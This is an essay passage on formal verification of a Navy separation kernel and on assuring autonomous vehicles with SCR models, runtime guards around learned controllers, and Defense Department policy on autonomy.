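The first two properties come from an earlier Defense Department project, the Mathematically Analyzed Separation Kernel, which Motorola used on smart cards. Zhao (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, notes that complete separation is too strict for most such kernels because their partitions need to communicate. The earlier kernel's rules therefore allow authorised communication. The Navy device's channels never exchange data, so its team could prove complete separation, which is easier to state.

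### From the specification to the code

The team translated the specification into TAME and used TAME to prove that the specification enforces data separation. Four of the properties concern single steps, so a prover can check the possible events one at a time. Temporal Separation concerns every reachable state, so proving it requires induction.

The team then sorted the code into three categories. Only the first, which corresponds to events in the specification, required formal verification. It made up less than 10 percent of the code, or fewer than 300 lines. Heitmeyer and colleagues call the proof for the other two categories "relatively trivial". One of these, "Other Code", matches no behaviour in the specification, and according to Zhao's 2015 survey, the team ignored it. Ignoring it is safe only if such code cannot touch a partition's data. A write to the wrong address anywhere in the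 kernel would break separation, so the security argument depends on sorting the code correctly.

The team annotated the code that did need verification with preconditions and postconditions, a method that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare introduced in the 1960s. A precondition states what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition states what is true afterwards. For example, if an event in the specification clears partition 1's input buffer, the precondition on the matching code might be that a pointer holds the buffer's address and a counter holds its length. The postcondition would be that every byte in that range is zero.

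Two mappings then connect the levels. One maps each concrete state of the program to an abstract state of the specification. For example, a range of zero bytes maps to "this buffer is clear". The other matches the preconditions and postconditions of each event with those on its code. If the match is right, running the code and then mapping the result gives the same abstract state as mapping first and then applying the event. Every run of the code therefore corresponds to a run of the specification, and the team had already proved that no run of the specification breaks separation.

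Zhao gives the effort for each part of the work:

| Work | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Writing the specification and stating data separation | 2.5 |
| Building the TAME model and proving the property | 3.5 |
| Showing that the code conforms to the specification | 5 |

Eleven weeks is very little time for a proof about a working kernel, but it does not include all the work involved. The group was already studying PEIP II in early 2002 and had tools and experience from PEIP I. The longest step was connecting the model to the code, even though the team had reduced that code to a few hundred lines.

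### The limits of the proof

The team developed the method to support a Common Criteria evaluation. It gave evaluators a readable specification, a machine-checked proof, and a documented argument linking these to the code. This was more than the standard required, since according to Zhao the treatment of the implementation may remain informal even at EAL 7.

The argument about the code is weaker than the proof about the specification. Heitmeyer and colleagues describe the proof as "mechanized" but the last step as a "demonstration" that the code conforms, and the plan in 2002 was for people to walk through the code. Zhao's 2017 survey describes this step as automatic, which is hard to reconcile with that plan. People most likely made at least part of the argument by hand, which would leave it open to misreadings of the C code, a kind of error that the mechanized proof in PVS avoids.

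The annotations also apply to source code, so the argument depends on the compiler translating it faithfully. It depends on the hardware too, because in PEIP II the processor's memory management unit enforces the access table. A faulty unit could let a process read another channel's memory even if the kernel had set everything up correctly. The five properties concern the contents of memory, so a program could satisfy all five and still leak information through timing, as in the leak the Network Pump was meant to limit.

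The seL4 kernel shows how much work it takes to close some of these gaps. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. They found 160 bugs in the code, 16 in testing and 144 during verification. Not all would have threatened security, but the numbers are a good reason to distrust code that has only been tested. A second proof showed that seL4 can act as a separation kernel and enforce rules about which partitions may send information to which. It covered 8,830 lines of C and took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months, on top of the first proof.

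By comparison, if all four NRL authors had worked full time for the eleven weeks, they would have spent about ten person-months. The two projects proved different things, though. seL4 is nearly three times the size of the Navy kernel and permits authorised communication, and its proof covers every line of the C code, whereas the NRL team formally verified only a small part of its kernel. For a small device with one strict rule, the less laborious method was a reasonable choice, provided someone competent checked the sorting and the mappings.

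The first seL4 proofs assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. For RISC-V, an open processor design, *seL4 and RISC-V Foundations form an alliance* reports a proof that extends to the machine code the processor runs. Verifying machine code matters because it can reveal faults, as it did in PROSPER, a much smaller kernel of about 750 lines. Researchers found that PROSPER failed to clear some registers after starting up and did not correctly restore some of the processor's flags when switching between partitions.

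## From critical software to autonomous systems, 2012–2026

Unlike the Navy's encryption device, which had to obey one strict rule that data must never pass between channels, an unmanned vehicle has to do many things in places its designers never saw. People must decide how much to leave to its software. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the military was leaving too little to software and underused even proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. The board gave several reasons, including poor design and rushed deployment. For commanders and operators, it summed up the problem as a lack of trust that autonomous functions would "operate as intended in all situations".

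They had some grounds for this. Systems then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because of the demands of recent conflicts, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The board treated trust as more than a question of correct software, and asked for training that builds trust as well as new ways to test autonomy. It also wanted the Department to stop classifying systems by "levels of autonomy", because these focused attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers share the work.

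Heitmeyer's *Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes two accidents in which such systems failed in very different ways. In one, in 2010, a Navy drone called Fire Scout lost contact with its operators and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. The system didn't meet the sensible requirement that its software bring the drone straight back to the airfield.

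In the other accident, a soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, changed its battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades. Proving that the receiver's code matched its specification would not have revealed the problem.

### Building a model from scenarios

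NRL brought together specialists in formal methods, adaptive agents and cognitive science to work on systems that need a lot of human oversight. In their first paper, *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (2013), they wrote that it was "unknown" how to develop such systems with high assurance. Heitmeyer, Pickett, Leonard and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* (2015), using a system for controlling unmanned vehicles as the example. In that system, a cognitive model predicts the operator's behaviour and an adaptive agent helps the operator. Both are meant to improve performance, while assurance comes from a formal model of the system.

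Somebody has to write that model, and Heitmeyer's group already knew that practitioners struggled to write SCR tables. But practitioners could extend and change existing tables without much trouble, and many of them already drew message sequence charts, which show the messages between the parts of a system in order. Such charts have no exact meaning and no clear rule for combining several of them. Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015), in *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a more precise version with three parts:

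- *Event Sequence Charts* each show one scenario as a series of events and responses.
- A *Mode Diagram* shows the system's modes and the transitions between them, with numbers that link it to the charts.
- A *Scenario Constraint* gives the starting values, the assumptions and the properties that the system must have.

A simple drone, for example, must come home when it loses radio contact. In chart 1, contact drops while the operator is flying the drone, and the system sets a course for the airfield. In chart 2, contact returns on the way back, and the operator regains control. The Mode Diagram has two modes, Piloted and Returning, with an arrow labelled 1 from Piloted to Returning and an arrow labelled 2 back to Piloted. The Scenario Constraint specifies that the drone starts in Piloted with contact, and that its course must be Home whenever it has no contact.

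The engineer does all this by hand, including naming the monitored quantity (Contact) and the controlled one (Course). The tool then builds two functions. One takes a mode and an event and gives the next mode, and the other takes a mode and an event and gives the new value of Course. In the notation of the SCR tables, the result is:

| Mode | Event | New mode | Course becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | @T(NOT Contact) | Returning | Home |
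| Returning | @T(Contact) | Piloted | Operator's choice |

Suppose a colleague adds a chart in which the drone circles for a minute after losing contact, in case the signal comes back. Losing contact in Piloted then leads to both Returning and Circling. The consistency checker reports a Disjointness error, and the two engineers have to agree on what the drone should do. The check is useful because each chart looks reasonable on its own.

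Missing scenarios are harder to catch. If nobody drew a chart in which the drone has too little fuel to reach the airfield, the drone would keep flying towards the airfield until it crashed. Heitmeyer and Leonard call a model generated from scenarios "inherently incomplete" and rely on the SCR checker to find the gaps. But the checker tests only condition tables for Coverage, and these are event tables, so they would pass despite the missing scenario.

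Simulation can expose some of these mistakes. The SCR simulator could not show continuous movement, so the team connected it to eBotworks, a three-dimensional simulator for unmanned ground vehicles. The SCR simulator acted as the vehicle's controller, while eBotworks moved the vehicle through a world of roads and packages and reported its position back. Checking properties during a simulated bomb-disposal task exposed an error in the model in which the vehicle came home with explosives it should have unloaded first. This is only one example, but reviewers can easily miss this kind of error because each step looks fine on its own.

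### The operator and the agent

Heitmeyer and Leonard distinguished two kinds of trust, following Dan Zwillinger of the defence company Raytheon. *System trust* is confidence that a system behaves as intended. *Operational trust* is a person's confidence that the system helps them do their job. They proposed building system trust with formal models and proofs, and operational trust with good interface design and simulations that users can try. The GPS receiver's designers could have been confident that it behaved as intended, but a soldier with a low battery had no good reason to trust it to help with the job.

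The agent belongs mainly to the operational side. Someone supervising several drones may need help when busy but find it a nuisance when things are quiet, and people differ in how much help they want. The 2015 team ran a pilot study on how much assistance suits different users. They evaluated the agent's design with synthesized user models instead of testing it directly on people. The 2013 paper had introduced this technique, which uses data from studies with participants to build simulated users.

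A designer can easily run simulated users through thousands of missions, but they can only reproduce behaviour learned from the data. Once real operators have an assistant, some stop checking its work and others learn to ignore it. A simulated user does neither unless the people in the original study did. The pilot could therefore help a designer choose among agents, but it was weak evidence about whether operators would be right to trust one.

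The team also reviewed a cognitive model that predicts when an operator is overloaded. If such a model triggers the agent, the formal model can specify exactly which tasks the agent takes over, what it tells the operator and how the operator takes those tasks back, but it cannot show that the prediction was right.

### What carries over

In a 2018 NATO talk, Heitmeyer sorted the problems of assuring autonomous systems by how new they were. Researchers had already solved some for other critical software. Acquiring requirements, composing models and verifying the implementation remained unsolved for all critical systems. Only human interaction and machine learning posed problems specific to autonomy. I think this view is better than treating autonomy as wholly new, and the group's earlier examples support much of it.

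Mode logic carries over best. Heitmeyer's 2013 slides include a model of ArduPilot, a software controller for drones that is always in one of six navigation modes during flight. The mode determines how the controller computes roll, pitch and throttle, much as the mode in the reactor example determined whether coolant flowed. Heitmeyer then added a video camera with its own modes and a rule that it cannot record while the drone is in Stabilize mode. Neither model contains this rule, so the camera's mode table needs a new transition to stop recording when the drone enters Stabilize. An engineer can find such interactions by hand in two small models, but the number of combinations makes this much harder with ten, which is why composing models is on Heitmeyer's list of unsolved problems.

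Faults and handovers to a human can be modelled in the same way. Another of Heitmeyer's examples is an altitude switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a threshold. Engineers first specify its normal behaviour, then add a warning light, a reset button for the pilot and a fault mode, which the system enters if, for instance, all three altimeters fail. Many properties of the extended model follow automatically from proofs about the normal one. Limits and alerts are also easy to state. One requirement in the slides is that the system notify the operator within half a second if two drones are on a collision course.

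The value of that last requirement depends on how accurately the system can locate the drones. If both drones broadcast their positions, software can calculate whether their paths cross. SCR is much less useful when one drone has to detect the other with a camera and a neural network.

The group used thresholds to reduce the weapons panel's pressure readings to a few ranges, but a camera image has no such thresholds. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits, and no cut-off on any pixel separates the images that contain a drone from those that don't. Engineers can write "if a drone is ahead, turn" in a table, but they cannot write a table that defines which images show a drone, which is why they train a network.

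The standard table checks don't help either, because an image classifier gives exactly one answer for every image and so satisfies Coverage and Disjointness even if every answer is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge, and proposes a new way to do it. In workshop slides, Redfield (2019) had raised the related problem of turning observations of a black-box system into a mathematical model fit for formal analysis.

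### A verified guard around a learned part

The main reply is that nobody needs to verify the learned part. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. A decision module switches to the backup whenever the system nears its safety limits. *GURU* (2026) traces how engineers used this pattern in flight control and spacecraft, and applies it to teams of learned agents, with a rules engine choosing between the agents and validated algorithms.

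Suppose a learned controller drives a ground vehicle at 20 metres per second, and a guard can override it by braking at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the guard needs half a second to react, the vehicle covers another 10 metres, so the guard must start reacting when an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. SCR's usual methods can handle this guard, which has two modes, one event and a property to prove, and the proof does not depend on how well the network drives.

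It also depends on assumptions about braking and the fallback. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop, so a guard set to 50 metres will fail. A guard set to 90 metres will interrupt the learned controller unnecessarily on dry roads. The fallback must also be safe. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, and a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

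Above all, the guard must be able to detect the danger. Range sensors can measure the distance to a wall but cannot determine whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees, and a guard that depends on that distinction has the same perception problem as the network it guards. Designers normally forbid the guard to use the network's outputs, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex*, because an error in the network could then cause errors in both. Their design, on which Sha also worked, relaxes this ban to improve performance while preserving the formal guarantees.

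The runtime monitor is also software, and it can be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) distinguishes validating a monitor, which means checking that its rules are right, from verifying that the compiled code carries them out. Validation still requires people who understand the mission. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, handles verification by proving that the code is equivalent to the monitor's specification, with what the paper calls "modest levels of effort". The Navy's separation-kernel work had relied partly on human argument for this step.

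*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents runtime guards as a complement to testing and verification when a realistic learned system can't be completely verified. That seems about right, since a guard can rule out some specific disasters but doesn't make the learned component perform its task well.

### AI-written proofs and the missing model

AI systems now write proofs that software can check, which removes much of the labour of theorem proving, but that labour may not have been the main obstacle. The formal work on the Navy's encryption device took eleven weeks. Heitmeyer's breakdown also includes acquiring the requirements, which took "years", and annotating the code, which took "many months". An AI system that constructed the proofs in an afternoon would have saved about three weeks, a small fraction of the total.

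AI could save more time on other tasks, such as annotating code, drafting tables from a prose document, or proposing scenarios that the engineers forgot, like the drone with too little fuel. The A-7 group's reviewers found it much easier to reject a wrong assumption than to notice a missing one. This suggests that an AI system could help reviewers by producing a long list of candidate assumptions for them to check.

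But someone still has to reject bad specifications. If an AI system had written the GPS receiver's specification and code and proved that they agreed, the receiver could still have reset its coordinates after a battery change. When proofs are easy to produce, the specification matters more, because it becomes the main place where a mistake can survive. A learned perception component often has no full specification to prove anything against, however good the prover is.

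### Defense Department and Navy policy

The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software and "realistic" operational testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to the Department of Defense announcement, a weapon must also have demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

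These phrases do not require formal methods, since a developer could offer either a proof or a large set of tests as part of rigorous verification. The demand for a demonstration under realistic conditions favors testing, because a proof about a model does not show how the system behaves in the field.

Part of the directive would translate well into SCR. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For a single target, this is the simple property *engage → selected*. For a group, the weapon has to recognise which objects belong to the group, so the property depends on perception. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

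The Navy's most visible problems with autonomy in 2026 are organisational. In June the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a public version of a classified report from March 2025. The Navy wants a hybrid fleet that is more dispersed than its traditional battle groups, and the GAO concluded that the Navy must first address leadership and organisational problems. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, according to Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). In December 2025 the Navy set up an acquisition office to bring together 47 separate programmes. The GAO acknowledges in *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that recent reorganisation may address its recommendations. Better software verification would not fix divided responsibility,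 though 47 programmes with separate requirements would presumably make verification harder.

Most of the documented influence between CHACS and defence policy on autonomy is from policy to the centre. The 2015 paper cites the Defense Science Board's report, and the Office of Naval Research funded the work. Nobody appears to have documented any influence of the centre's methods on the directive or on the Navy's plans for unmanned systems. The directive's call for rigorous verification resembles what CHACS has long advocated, but it also resembles much of ordinary safety engineering. The Department also issued the first version of the directive six months before the NRL team's 2013 paper on controlling drones.
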